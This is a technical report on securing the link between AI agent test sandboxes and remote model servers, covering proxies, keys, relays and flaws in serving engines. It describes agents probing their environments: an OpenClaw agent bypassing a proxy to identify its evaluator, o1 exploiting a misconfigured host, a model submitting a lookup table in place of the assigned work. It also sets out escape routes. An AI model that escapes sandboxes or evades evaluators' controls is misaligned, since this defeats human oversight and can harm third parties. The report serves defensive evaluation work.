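# The connection between an AI agent's test environment and a remote model server: security risks and isolation designs

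## How an agent evaluation is wired and why the model runs elsewhere

An agent evaluation is a test in which a language model uses tools, such as a command line or a code editor, to work through a task, and a program scores the result. AI companies, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations to find out whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network or rebuild scientific software. Evaluators cannot know beforehand which commands the model will issue, so they execute them in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine. The model usually runs elsewhere, on servers operated by its developer or a cloud company.

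The test environment and the model's servers must stay in contact because an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Each step requires a message to the servers and a message back. An otherwise sealed test environment therefore keeps at least one connection open, and the test's safety depends partly on that connection. This became a pressing concern in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped a sealed sandbox during an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

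### One turn of the loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and inference is the computation of a reply from them. The inference server holds the weights and runs inference, and other programs reach it through an API, a fixed format for requests and replies. A model cannot run commands on its own, so ordinary software called a scaffold sends it the history so far, reads the reply and carries out any tool call the reply contains. A model running in this loop is an agent. Many papers call the scaffold a "harness". *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses that word for the layer outside the model that manages instructions, session history, tool interfaces and permissions. The inference link is everything between the scaffold and the inference server (addresses, proxies, credentials, network path, message format).

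*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles a request from standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each one accepts, and the conversation so far. It sends this request to the API over HTTP, the protocol of the web, with a credential attached. The server arranges the items into a single prompt and splits the text into tokens, short pieces that each correspond to an integer. The model then generates new tokens, which the server streams back. The reply is either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command that prints README.md. If it is a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the call and its output to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation again. The loop ends when the model replies with a final message.

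One request, one reply and one tool result make a turn. (Usage varies: Bolin counts everything between a user's message and the agent's final answer as one turn, which may include hundreds of tool calls.)

The model never touches the sandbox directly; it produces text, and the scaffold acts on it. The scaffold then sends whatever a command prints to the inference server, because the model needs that output to choose the next step. So data from the sandbox reaches a remote machine turn after turn, even if the sandbox has no network card.

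### Where the scaffold sits

The scaffold can stay outside the sandbox and send in only the tool calls. Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), usually works this way. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect issues the commands from outside, and nothing happens in the sandbox unless Inspect starts it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, uses the same separation in Hawk, its system for running Inspect evaluations on a cluster of machines. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a design in which a trusted process, the runner, makes every model call. The untrusted sandbox has neither an API key nor the address of the gateway to the models. By default, it can reach only the cluster's name-lookup service and the other containers of its own run.

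This placement works only if the evaluator knows which code runs where. A tool in Inspect is Python code that runs in the evaluation process, and only the work it requests through the sandbox interface happens in the container. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that disabling the container's network therefore doesn't restrict the evaluation process or the model provider. A web-search tool, for instance, still works. METR's runner also has open egress (unrestricted outgoing traffic) because it needs to reach the model gateway and install packages. The scaffold thus has the credentials and network access that the sandbox lacks, and it reads text that an untrusted agent helped produce. UK AISI expects that sandboxed agents may one day try injection attacks on Inspect's own Python code.

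Other agents, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, are programs that users install with the loop already built in. Testing them as users run them means putting the scaffold inside the sandbox with the tools, so calls to the model start in the untrusted environment. UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes how Inspect handles this. The evaluator points the program at a local address inside the container, where a proxy relays its requests to the model under test. The container needs no route to the internet for this. But any process in the container can reach the proxy, so the agent can send its own requests over the link, whereas in the other arrangement only the scaffold writes them.

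Some tools, such as web search, page fetching and code execution, can also run at the model provider. An agent that requested one of these would reach the network regardless of the sandbox's rules, so the bridge blocks them unless the evaluator allows them. Zhou and colleagues also sent remote model calls through a relay on the evaluation host, but left their containers with public internet access.

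In the third arrangement, the developer runs the scaffold, sandbox and inference server on its own systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers both this arrangement and tests of Claude models that outside partners run with their own scaffolds and sandboxes. For cybersecurity tests in both cases, Anthropic's default is to let the sandbox connect only to the model's API. A developer-run test need not use the public internet, and the developer can monitor both ends of the link. But it also puts the agent closer to the model's weights. Anthropic now counts its own models "hacking out of Anthropic systems" among the risks it has to plan for, alongside the older risk of weight theft. Outsiders also have to trust the developer's report of the results, which is one reason external evaluators exist.

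### Why inference is usually remote

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so developers of closed models keep the weights on machines they control and give outsiders only the model's replies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written-out reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each token. White-box access covers the full internal state and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). The paper combines these depths with the amount of technical information an evaluator receives to define three access levels.

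| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that hangs on the results |

Outsiders are often limited to black-box queries and given little time. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers worry that deeper access will leak information (token probabilities alone can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture) and take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think technical safeguards and practices from other industries can probably address both concerns. One safeguard is to offer some grey-box and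 white-box tools through an API while the parameters stay where they are, so deeper access would not necessarily bring the model closer to the sandbox.

Hardware is another reason to run the model elsewhere. The sample configuration in UK AISI's documentation gives a sandbox one processor core and half a gigabyte of memory, which almost any server can supply many times over. Large models need accelerators, the scarce and expensive chips that perform inference. Even a sandbox with its own accelerator may have far too little memory. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building and training biological AI tools, so it gave each sandbox an Nvidia A10G card with 24 GB of memory. One of the models tested was Qwen3.8-2.4T. If the name refers to 2.4 trillion parameters, as such names usually do, the weights would take up 2,400 GB at one byte each, enough to fill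 a hundred of those cards. An accelerator reserved for a single run would also sit idle whenever the agent was compiling code or waiting for a command to finish, while a shared inference server uses that time for other people's requests. In *ReproBAIT*, which bought replies by the token, the average cost per attempt was between $12.73 and $31.24 depending on the task, including the sandbox's own GPU.

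Evaluators also want to run the same test on many models, which is easier when they don't have to install every model beside every sandbox. Inspect includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations that, according to UK AISI, run on any model. METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* describes the single gateway through which METR sends its model calls. The gateway holds the keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and other providers, and checks which users may call which model. Zhou and colleagues paired four scaffolds with five models and ran each of the 20 combinations on 328 cases, for a total of 6,560 runs.

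Holding the scaffold constant also matters for the results. When Muthupandiyan and colleagues moved the model Kimi K3 from a simple loop to Claude Code, its score on one task fell from 71.9% of the original tool's performance to zero, probably because of trouble with tool calls. The scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol changed by at most 1.6 percentage points when each model ran in its own maker's scaffold instead. The comparison had one attempt per combination, so these differences are rough, but a scaffold that suits one model could distort a ranking.

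Whether an evaluator has to run the model remotely depends on the model. An outside evaluator of a closed model does, because the developer will not share the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, so remote inference is a choice made for cost and convenience, and an evaluator who is worried enough about the risks could run the model locally instead.

### What a capable agent might reach

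The adversary in this setting is the agent under test, even if it has no goal of escaping. A capable agent with a hard task tries whatever seems likely to help complete it, which can include using the test infrastructure it finds in its environment.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case in which OpenAI's o1 model, during a hacking exercise, found a misconfigured management interface on the evaluation host and used it to read protected files. The paper's benchmark gives an agent a shell inside a container, since evaluators grant code execution by design, and measures whether it can get out. Each of the 18 tasks is built around a known type of flaw, and the container runs inside a virtual machine that confines any agent that escapes. The larger models easily exploited common misconfigurations.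 No model in the first round solved the hardest tasks, but Claude Mythos Preview, added within months, saturated the benchmark. While building the tasks, the team also found four unintended escape routes, two of which relied on default login credentials in the virtual machine.

The models in that benchmark had instructions to escape, and most of the flaws were deliberate, so the scores measure ability and are weak evidence of inclination. *ReproBAIT* has a milder example of inclination. Muthupandiyan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to train a generator of protein structures. In all six attempts, it instead submitted a lookup table of known structures, which on average scored about as well as the original tool. Its sandbox had no internet access, and nothing suggests that it tried to get out. The agent to plan for is one that combines this habit of skipping the assigned work to get a high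 score with the skills measured by the escape benchmark.

The nearest targets for an agent that cheats are the reference solutions and hidden tests, which have to be stored somewhere. Muthupandiyan and colleagues kept the test data and scoring logic in a second container that the agent did not share. METR recommends cutting all network access to any container that holds such material, even when other containers in the same run are allowed online. The scoring system is also a target, because an agent that can change how it works doesn't need the answers.

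An agent can also benefit from reaching other runs, which may contain partial solutions or offer more permissions. METR's network rules stop the containers of one run from contacting those of another. By default, Inspect does not give a Docker container write access to folders on the host because, according to UK AISI, a malicious agent could use such a folder to loosen the restrictions on later runs. Through the internet, an agent can reach published solutions, more computing resources and other people's machines, so a failed test can start to harm third parties.

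The model weights are usually the part of the setup furthest from the agent. To reach them from an outside evaluator's sandbox, an agent would have to get across the inference link and then into the inference server. An agent tested on the developer's own systems starts closer to the weights.

### A worked case

To compare designs for the link, this report uses an illustrative evaluation of 500 runs, each with 200 turns. The scaffold sends an average of 40,000 tokens per turn and gets 500 back, at about 4 bytes per token. For scale, *ReproBAIT* reports 72 scored attempts and *AgentS4D* reports 6,560 runs.

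| Quantity | Working | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the model | 500 runs × 200 turns | 100,000 |
| Data sent from the test side | 100,000 × 40,000 tokens × 4 bytes | 16 GB |
| Data returned | 100,000 × 500 tokens × 4 bytes | 0.2 GB |
| Transcripts and logs | 500 runs × 20 MB (assumed) | 10 GB |

An average request of 40,000 tokens is about 160 KB and a 500-token reply is about 2 KB, so the test side sends about 80 bytes for every byte it receives. This average assumes that the scaffold occasionally shortens the history. Codex, for example, replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Without shortening, 200 replies of 500 tokens would alone bring the last request to about 100,000 tokens. The evaluators want to keep the transcripts and logs to read afterwards.

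Most of the 16 GB is repetition, because each request contains nearly everything in the one before. Prompt caching lets the server reuse its earlier computation on the repeated part, but the scaffold still has to send that part. The scaffold can send less only if the server keeps the history. OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* documents such an arrangement, in which each turn the scaffold sends only the new items and a reference to the previous response. InfoQ, a software news site, puts the new tool output at 1 to 3 KB per turn in typical coding work. At that rate, the outward total would fall from 16 GB to about 0.1 to 0.3 GB.

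Not every setup can save data this way. Bolin explains that Codex resends everything mainly to keep each request self-contained and to serve customers who do not want OpenAI to store their data. Inspect's bridge does not store responses, so it rejects requests that refer to a stored one. For an evaluator who has not yet chosen a scaffold, 16 GB is the safer figure to plan around.

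## Addresses, proxies and keys at the sandbox end

The scaffold sends each of the 100,000 requests in the worked case. To do this, it needs a name to look up, a network route, a credential, a configuration that ties these together and usually a proxy. A developer who uses a coding agent sets these up once and forgets about them, but an evaluator has to consider what an agent could learn from each one and what the agent could do by using or changing it.

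### What a model call needs

Programs usually refer to a server by name, and the domain name system (DNS) converts the name into the numeric address that the network uses. Internal names tend to be descriptive and may contain the organization's domain, a service's purpose or an employee's username, so an agent that can read its sandbox's lookup settings may find out who is running the test. Lookups can also carry information out of the sandbox, because a name server that lacks an answer forwards the query to other servers. The usual remedy is to answer lookups locally. In "lockdown", one of the networks that METR offers for sandboxes in small virtual machines, the host machine answers with placeholder addresses, and the virtual machine never receives a real one.

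The route from the test side to the model's gateway may also lead to other machines nearby. Cloud providers, for example, run metadata services at fixed internal addresses, where a machine can get information about itself and often temporary credentials. METR blocks sandboxes on its Kubernetes cluster from two such services and from its main internal network, whatever an individual task requests. In lockdown, the virtual machine has no network card. A relay inside it forwards each connection to a proxy outside, which allows connections only to hosts on an allowlist.

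A proxy can check where a request is going, refuse some kinds of request, add a credential and keep a log, but an agent can still do anything the proxy relays. METR runs one for sandboxes that need some web access, for instance to download packages. Unless the evaluator adds further rules, it accepts only requests that fetch data, and an agent can copy a code repository from GitHub but not upload changes to it. METR warns that a request to fetch something can still carry data out. An agent can also attack the proxy itself. A package proxy and DNS were both involved in the 2026 incidents in which evaluation agents reached outside systems.

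The credential is usually an API key, a string that the provider accepts as proof that the sender may use an account. An agent that obtains the key, or anyone it passes the key to, can call models outside the evaluation's budget and records. The standard remedy is to keep the real key outside the sandbox and have a proxy add it to requests. Red Hat (2026) does this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on its cloud platform for developers. OpenClaw holds only placeholder keys, and the proxy inserts the real key that matches each request's destination. Network rules let OpenClaw's gateway contact only the proxy and DNS. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to route AI agent inference* (2026) describes a similar router, which removes any credentials the sandbox supplied before adding the real ones. *Caging the Agents* (2026) presents a security design for AI agents in healthcare, developed in response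 to exposed credentials and other problems in its authors' own production system. The accompanying release includes a credential proxy that runs beside each agent and templates for giving every agent its own allowlist.

These proxies protect the key, but any process that can reach the proxy can still make calls on the account. An evaluator can limit this access by using a separate token for each run. NVIDIA's *Agents and sandboxes* documents an evaluation tool whose local mode keeps the real key in a trusted parent process and gives each agent a token that only the local bridge accepts. But the coding agent OpenCode calls NVIDIA's service directly, so it receives the real key, and Claude Code needs its own Anthropic key on backends that have no bridge. An evaluator therefore has to check each combination of agent and backend.

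Configuration files and environment variables hold the server's address, the model's name and the location of the credential. An agent that reads them learns how the sandbox connects to the model server. If the agent can edit them, or if a file supplied with the task can override them, the scaffold may send its requests to a different server with the key attached. To prevent this, a component outside the sandbox can enforce the settings that matter, regardless of what the files inside contain.

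How much of this an agent can reach depends mainly on where the scaffold runs.

| Part of the link | Scaffold outside the sandbox | Scaffold inside, calling a remote API itself | Scaffold inside, calling through a bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | None for the model's server | The provider's or gateway's name | A local address |
| Route | None to the model's server | An open route to the provider or gateway | None needed beyond the container |
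| Proxy | Out of reach | Optional, and reachable | The local end is reachable |
| Credential | Held by the scaffold | In the sandbox, unless a proxy adds it | A placeholder or a token for one run |
| Configuration | Held by the scaffold | Readable, often editable | Readable, but the evaluator chooses the key and the model |

### What OpenClaw learned about its sandbox

In April 2026, UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reported an experiment in which the scaffold, OpenClaw, ran inside the sandbox. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes OpenClaw as a framework that connects a language model to a command line, files, browsers and messaging services. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, credentials and configuration belong to a trusted gateway, and isolated tool execution is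 off by default. In the experiment, the agent could read the configuration from within its container.

UK AISI blocked all of an agent's external network access except through internal proxies to language model APIs, then asked the agent to investigate its own deployment, including its purpose. The agent worked out that it was running at UK AISI from domain names in the network configuration and in certificates (the files that servers present to prove their identity). It learned an employee's full name from a username in the DNS settings, and identified the cloud provider and specific hardware from hardware identifiers and version strings. It also used its own configuration files to reconstruct how UK AISI routes and authenticates model calls through an internal proxy.

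The largest disclosure came through the model API itself, where a single call returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models. The agent used these names to put together an accurate chronology of research at UK AISI, which was evaluating it. *How OpenClaw Escaped Its Sandbox Without Escaping* (Pignati, 2026), an account for the security company NeuralTrust, gives some of the themes: ciphers and hiding messages in text for the earlier models, and evaluation awareness and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) for the later ones.

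UK AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round of prompting, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information in other ways. UK AISI first placed a proxy next to the agent to add the real credentials, so the agent saw only dummy keys and generic addresses. The agent bypassed the proxy, connected directly to the services behind it and read the organization's name from their certificates. A proxy in the same Kubernetes pod as an agent shares its network, so the agent can use every route the proxy can unless a rule separates them. According to Pignati, UK AISI then added a rule that confined the agent's process to local addresses and left the proxy as its only way out.

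The agent could still get the list of models, because it was allowed to call the API that supplied it. In its last reported change, UK AISI allowlisted individual API functions, so that the proxy passed requests to generate content and refused requests for other information. This restriction does little harm to an evaluation, since an agent rarely needs to know which other models exist. Pignati describes no further round, so it is unclear how much the agent could still have learned.

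The experiment tested what the agent could discover. The agent exploited no software flaw and never left its container, despite the word "escaped" in Pignati's title. UK AISI asked it to look around, so the result is little evidence of how often an agent would do this unprompted. In its post, UK AISI does not say which model was behind OpenClaw or how many attempts there were, and the findings are best read as proof that at least one agent could do it. According to Pignati, the credentials the agent found were short-lived and narrow in scope, which would have limited the damage from a leak.

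Discovery still matters to an evaluator. Many of UK AISI's tests need the agent to use outside services, and an agent that knows its operator's name or the internal network's layout might include them in a request, either because a web page tricked it or through its own reasoning. Knowledge of the proxies and routes could also help it find something to attack. The agent also concluded from what it found that it was inside a sandboxed evaluation, and that belief may change how a model behaves and spoil the result. Removing clues helps prevent leaks but may not keep a model from working out that it is being tested, because, as UK AISI points out, an unusually empty environment is itself a sign of a test.

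Counts of known software flaws would have been a poor guide to these risks. Suwansathit and colleagues classified 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Only two concerned its interface to model providers, while 121 concerned the gateway's connections. They attribute the low count to the novelty of that interface and warn against taking it as a sign of safety. UK AISI's agent got its information from ordinary settings and permitted calls, which a list of security advisories would not include.

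### How METR's tooling carries a call

Hawk, METR's evaluation system, runs the whole connection to the model server outside the agent's sandbox. The trusted runner identifies itself to METR's gateway, Middleman, with a short-lived token, and Middleman adds the provider's key and forwards the request. When a reply contains a tool call, the runner executes it in the sandbox through the cluster's management interface, which the sandbox's network rules generally do not affect. Hawk rejects any evaluation configuration that contains an API key.

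A gateway that holds providers' keys is an obvious target, so METR limits what a mistake in its gateway, Middleman, could expose. Administrators can edit the address Middleman uses for each provider, and a wrong or malicious edit might send a key to an outsider's server. To prevent this, Middleman sends each key only to hosts listed for it in a separate deployment setting. Middleman doesn't need a stored key for some services. It signs requests to Amazon's model service with its own cloud identity, and can exchange that identity for a temporary Google token.

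METR also limits what the gateway's error messages reveal. Middleman returns the same error for a model that doesn't exist and a model the caller isn't allowed to use, so callers can't discover model names by guessing. It replaces Amazon's authorization errors, which name the account and the model, with a generic message. When Middleman refuses a tool such as web search, the error omits the name of the setting that would allow it. METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that this is because the caller may be the model under evaluation. OpenClaw exploited this kind of leak, though in Hawk the agent's commands can't reach the gateway.

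Much of this protection depends on configuration settings. At Hawk's "standard" level, the default unless an operator changes it, the task's own files determine whether the sandbox gets internet access. At "strict", the evaluator's configuration determines this. If it lists permitted hosts, they replace the task's own list. If it allows no internet access, Hawk does not start a task that requests it. According to METR's *Running evaluations*, runs that use restricted credentials can call only the models they declare.

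The sandbox's rules do not cover tools that run at the model provider, so an evaluator could lock down every container and still leave the agent able to search the web through the provider. METR therefore advises treating such a tool as a grant of network access. Middleman can reject requests to search the web or fetch pages and files by link, but only if the operator has turned the restriction on, the whole evaluation runs at the strict setting, and it uses restricted credentials. The restriction never applies to evaluations that run on a user's own credentials.

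### How Inspect's bridge carries a call

Inspect's bridge, the local proxy for coding agents inside the sandbox, accepts model calls in the format of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. UK AISI keeps the real API keys on the host and lets the evaluator's settings override most of what the agent can request. If the agent names a model that the evaluator has not listed, the call goes to the evaluation's default model and Inspect logs a warning. The bridge drops nearly all HTTP headers from the agent's software, since a header can change billing, limits or the behavior of the request. Images and documents have to be included in the request itself, because a machine outside the sandbox would fetch any link the agent sent.

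An evaluator can map extra model names to real models, which helps with agents like Claude Code that make background calls to a smaller model. UK AISI warns against mapping a name to a model that grades or monitors the run, because the agent could then call its own grader.

The evaluator can also offer tools that run on the host, such as a database search. By default, the bridge runs one of these tools only if the model proposed that exact call in its reply, and only once per proposal. This prevents a program in the sandbox from calling host tools by itself. But with most current GPT models, Codex CLI has the model write a script that calls the tools, so the bridge has no proposal to match and denies the calls. To use this combination, the evaluator has to turn the check off, and the bridge then executes any call it receives for those tools.

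UK AISI acknowledges limits to running the scaffold inside the sandbox. A capable model may gain root (full administrative control of its container) and could then tamper with the bridge there, including the replies the agent receives. Inspect logs every model call, but the record is less reliable because the history and tool results in each call come from the agent's side, which can misreport them. If the evaluator needs a reliable record of tool calls, UK AISI recommends an agent whose loop Inspect runs itself. Code in the sandbox can also read any credential the evaluator places there, however the bridge handles its own keys.

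The bridge blocks web search by default, but most of the ready-made coding agents in Inspect SWE, UK AISI's companion package, enable it. Inspect also has a second bridge, for agents written in Python, which runs the agent inside the evaluation process with access to the host's network and files. UK AISI tells evaluators not to use this second bridge with a model that may try to get around controls.

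UK AISI has helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and Apollo Research adopt its sandboxing tools, so these choices affect tests beyond its own.

### Redirected model traffic and exposed keys

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) reports work by the security company Check Point on a flaw in Claude Code that let a malicious project collect a user's API key. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. Claude Code reads a settings file from the project it is working on, so that a team can share its preferences. That file could change the address to which Claude Code sends its model calls, and every call carried the user's API key. Claude Code started making calls when the user opened a project, before the user had confirmed that they trusted it, so opening a malicious project was enough to expose the key.

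Donenfeld and Vanunu found that someone with a stolen key could make paid model calls and also read, add and delete colleagues' stored files. This was possible because Anthropic lets team members share a workspace, and files there belong to the workspace, not to one member's key. The early calls also contained file names and recent descriptions of code changes, so redirected traffic would have exposed some of the project even without the key.

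Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later by making Claude Code wait for the user's confirmation before sending any request. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists versions before 2.0.65 as affected. Check Point had earlier found two ways project files could make Claude Code run commands without clear consent. Anthropic fixed those in August and September 2025 by showing a more explicit warning and blocking the commands until they were approved.

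The victim in Check Point's scenario is a developer who opens a stranger's project. In an evaluation, the agent may be able to edit the project's settings itself, and there is often nobody present to answer a prompt. UK AISI notes that agents under test typically run with their permission prompts turned off. A fix that relies on a person's consent is therefore less protective in an unattended test. If the sandbox contains only a placeholder key, as the current rule for evaluations requires, a redirected call exposes the conversation but no usable credential. A network that allows connections only to the evaluator's proxy would stop the call from reaching another server directly.

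## Inference software, intermediaries and model output at the serving end

The evaluator usually cannot see what happens to a request after it leaves the test side. The request passes through a gateway, waits in a queue and reaches the serving engine, which is the program that runs the model. The reply then returns to the scaffold. All of these programs handle input that someone else wrote, and researchers have found serious weaknesses in several of them.

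### From the network edge to the reply

METR's Middleman is a gateway for one organization, while commercial gateways, often called relays or routers, sell access to many providers' models. A commercial gateway attaches credentials and forwards requests, but it also chooses a provider account for each request and counts tokens for billing, according to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026). It has to decrypt a request to do this, so it holds the whole prompt, the reply and all tool data in readable form.

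Behind the gateway, requests from many customers wait in a queue. According to TechRadar's *Security flaws in key Nvidia enterprise tool*, a serving engine such as NVIDIA's Triton can run several models at once and groups similar requests. Grouping keeps the accelerators busy. The engine first checks the request's fields, converts the text to tokens and decodes any images or other media. It then looks in a cache for earlier computation it can reuse. A large model is spread over several chips or machines, so parts of the engine also exchange messages. Finally, the engine streams tokens back, and in many setups it also extracts tool calls from the model's text.

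One program therefore combines a web server, media decoders and a distributed computing system, much of it built on third-party code. It takes input from anyone who can call the model, and it runs on the machines that hold the model's weights.

### Intermediaries that change the traffic

A relay that can read the traffic can also change it, and the scaffold cannot reliably detect the change. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider uses cryptography to guarantee that the reply a customer receives is the one the model produced. They tested 28 paid relays, bought through online marketplaces and shops, and 400 free ones collected from public communities. One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code. Two relays used triggers that made their tampering harder to detect. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials the researchers had planted as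 bait, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

Honest relays can also become dangerous if their operators secure them badly. Liu and colleagues set up weakly configured decoys, which handled 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. In 401 sessions, the agent was already running in a mode that doesn't ask for approval.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), a smaller study, tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. It confirmed no injection of malicious code in 3,332 responses to harmless coding and setup requests. The two results are compatible, because if 9 in 428 relays inject code, a random sample of 20 would include no such relay about two-thirds of the time. However, neither sample was random, and the smaller study left out relays that took only cryptocurrency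 or lacked an English interface. Its requests also gave relays no credentials to steal and no running agent to exploit.

Wu and colleagues compared each relay's answers to factual questions with answers from the official API. In the first round, they flagged seven of the ten cheap relays, and two of the ten that charged the official price or more, because the answers differed too much. A relay may have substituted a cheaper model, but changed instructions, settings or cached answers could have the same effect. When the researchers retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven gained or lost a flag. An evaluator who uses such a relay may therefore not be scoring the model as the official API serves it, and a single check at the start wouldn't rule this out.

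Billing was also unreliable. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. At one of them, where the researchers could check the account balance, they were charged for the extra tokens.

The attacker in these studies is the relay's operator, and neither study involves an agent under test. The operator needs no software flaw and no access to the provider's internal network, because customers send their traffic to the relay voluntarily. An evaluator can avoid this risk by calling the provider directly or running a gateway of its own. (Another proposal is to end the encrypted session inside a hardware enclave, so that the operator can't read it.)

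A private gateway still depends on other people's code. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteLLM as the dominant open-source router, with more than 240 million downloads of its container image. In March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on Python's public package index and harvested credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. An organization that installed either version would have exposed its keys for model providers even if it had kept those keys out of every sandbox.

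### Flaws in serving engines

The published flaws differ most in the access an attacker needs. Some can be exploited by anyone who can call the model. Others require access to the server's internal network, and a few are exploited through a model file that the operator downloads.

vLLM, an open-source engine, has had flaws of all three kinds. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* puts its downloads at over 3 million a month. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes an information leak and a memory-corruption bug that together let an attacker run commands on the server through the ordinary model API. A default installation asks for no login, and requiring an API key did not close the hole. The memory bug was in a media decoder that has its own entry in the public list of flaws, as Red Hat points out. An operator could thus have been exposed by code that the vLLM developers did not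 write. Orca Security, a cloud security company, reported no confirmed attacks at the time and advised operators to update immediately.

Any user of the affected API could also exploit another vLLM flaw, which involved unsafe deserialization, according to OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software. Programs serialize data into bytes to send or store it, and deserialize the bytes to get the data back. Deserializing some formats, including Python's pickle, can run code, so a program that deserializes a stranger's data may run the stranger's code. In vLLM, an attacker could crash the server process or possibly take control of it.

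These two flaws matter most for a sealed test, because the inference link has to carry model requests. A network rule that permits only the model API would still let a harmful request through. An agent can most easily exploit such a flaw when it shares its sandbox with the scaffold and can write its own requests. A bridge that forwards only the necessary fields restricts what gets through, and evaluators can also turn off media input when a test doesn't use it.

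Most of the other deserialization flaws were in the messaging between parts of an engine. Oligo Security, which found many of them, traced them to code that developers had copied from one project to another, sometimes line for line. According to The Hacker News (2025), the original flaw was in Meta's Llama framework, and the same pattern appeared in software from NVIDIA and Microsoft and in the open-source engines vLLM and SGLang. BeyondMachines, a security news site, reports that Meta fixed its version in October 2024 by switching from pickle to JSON, a format that holds only data. NVIDIA instead made its TensorRT-LLM engine verify where messages come from. vLLM made a newer engine the default, leaving the old code only partly fixed.

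An internal messaging port should be unreachable from outside, so these flaws are less of a threat where the operator has separated the networks properly. They are more serious if an attacker has already broken into a neighboring machine or if a port is open by mistake.

Several flaws in SGLang became public before they were patched. A researcher at Orca Security found three deserialization flaws, two of which let an attacker without a login run code on servers that exposed certain optional features to the network. The maintainers had not responded when Orca published its findings. According to vuln.today (2026), a site that tracks flaws, one of the three was publicly recorded on 12 March 2026 and patched on 8 April. In May, CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, reported three more in *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path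 traversal vulnerability* (2026), again with no patch and no reply from the maintainers. Two of these let an attacker with network access to the service run code if its multimodal generation mode was on. Action1's *CVE-2026-14890* covers another deserialization flaw, which has a patch and no verified exploitation.

According to CERT/CC, a flaw in SGLang could let a remote attacker copy all of a model's weights from a server that had no API keys configured, and a related flaw could reveal the server's keys. No patch existed when CERT/CC published its note. A badly configured inference engine can therefore undo the protection that remote inference is supposed to give the weights.

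Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* reports three flaws that together could give a remote attacker without a login full control of a Triton server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server* lists the possible consequences as stolen models, intercepted data, altered replies and attacks on other machines on the same network. Wiz reported the flaws to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released a patch on 4 August. An attacker would need to send requests to Triton itself, so a remote customer's chances of exploiting the flaws depend on which requests the gateway in front of Triton lets through. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) reports that contestants at the Pwn2Own hacking competition demonstrated another Triton flaw, which NVIDIA has also patched.

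A flaw can also affect a server that accepts no outside requests. NVD (2026) records a vLLM flaw that let an attacker run code on a server by publishing a malicious model for the operator to load. It also records a separate flaw that made vLLM ignore, for some model types, the operator's explicit ban on running code supplied with a model. Both flaws matter to evaluators who download open-weight models and run them themselves.

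| Engine and flaw | Class | Severity (out of 10) | Attacker's way in | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | Information leak and memory corruption | 9.8 | Normal model API | Version 0.14.1 | Orca Security |
| vLLM, PYSEC-2026-2018 | Unsafe deserialization | Not given | Normal model API | Version 0.11.1 | OSV |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-30165 | Unsafe deserialization | 8.0 | Internal messaging | Partial | BeyondMachines |
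| vLLM, CVE-2026-41523 | Inadequate check when loading a model | Not given | A published model | Version 0.22.0 | NVD |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-27893 | Ignored security setting | Not given | A published model | Version 0.18.0 | NVD |
| TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-23254 | Unsafe deserialization | 8.8 | Internal messaging | Version 0.18.2 | BeyondMachines |
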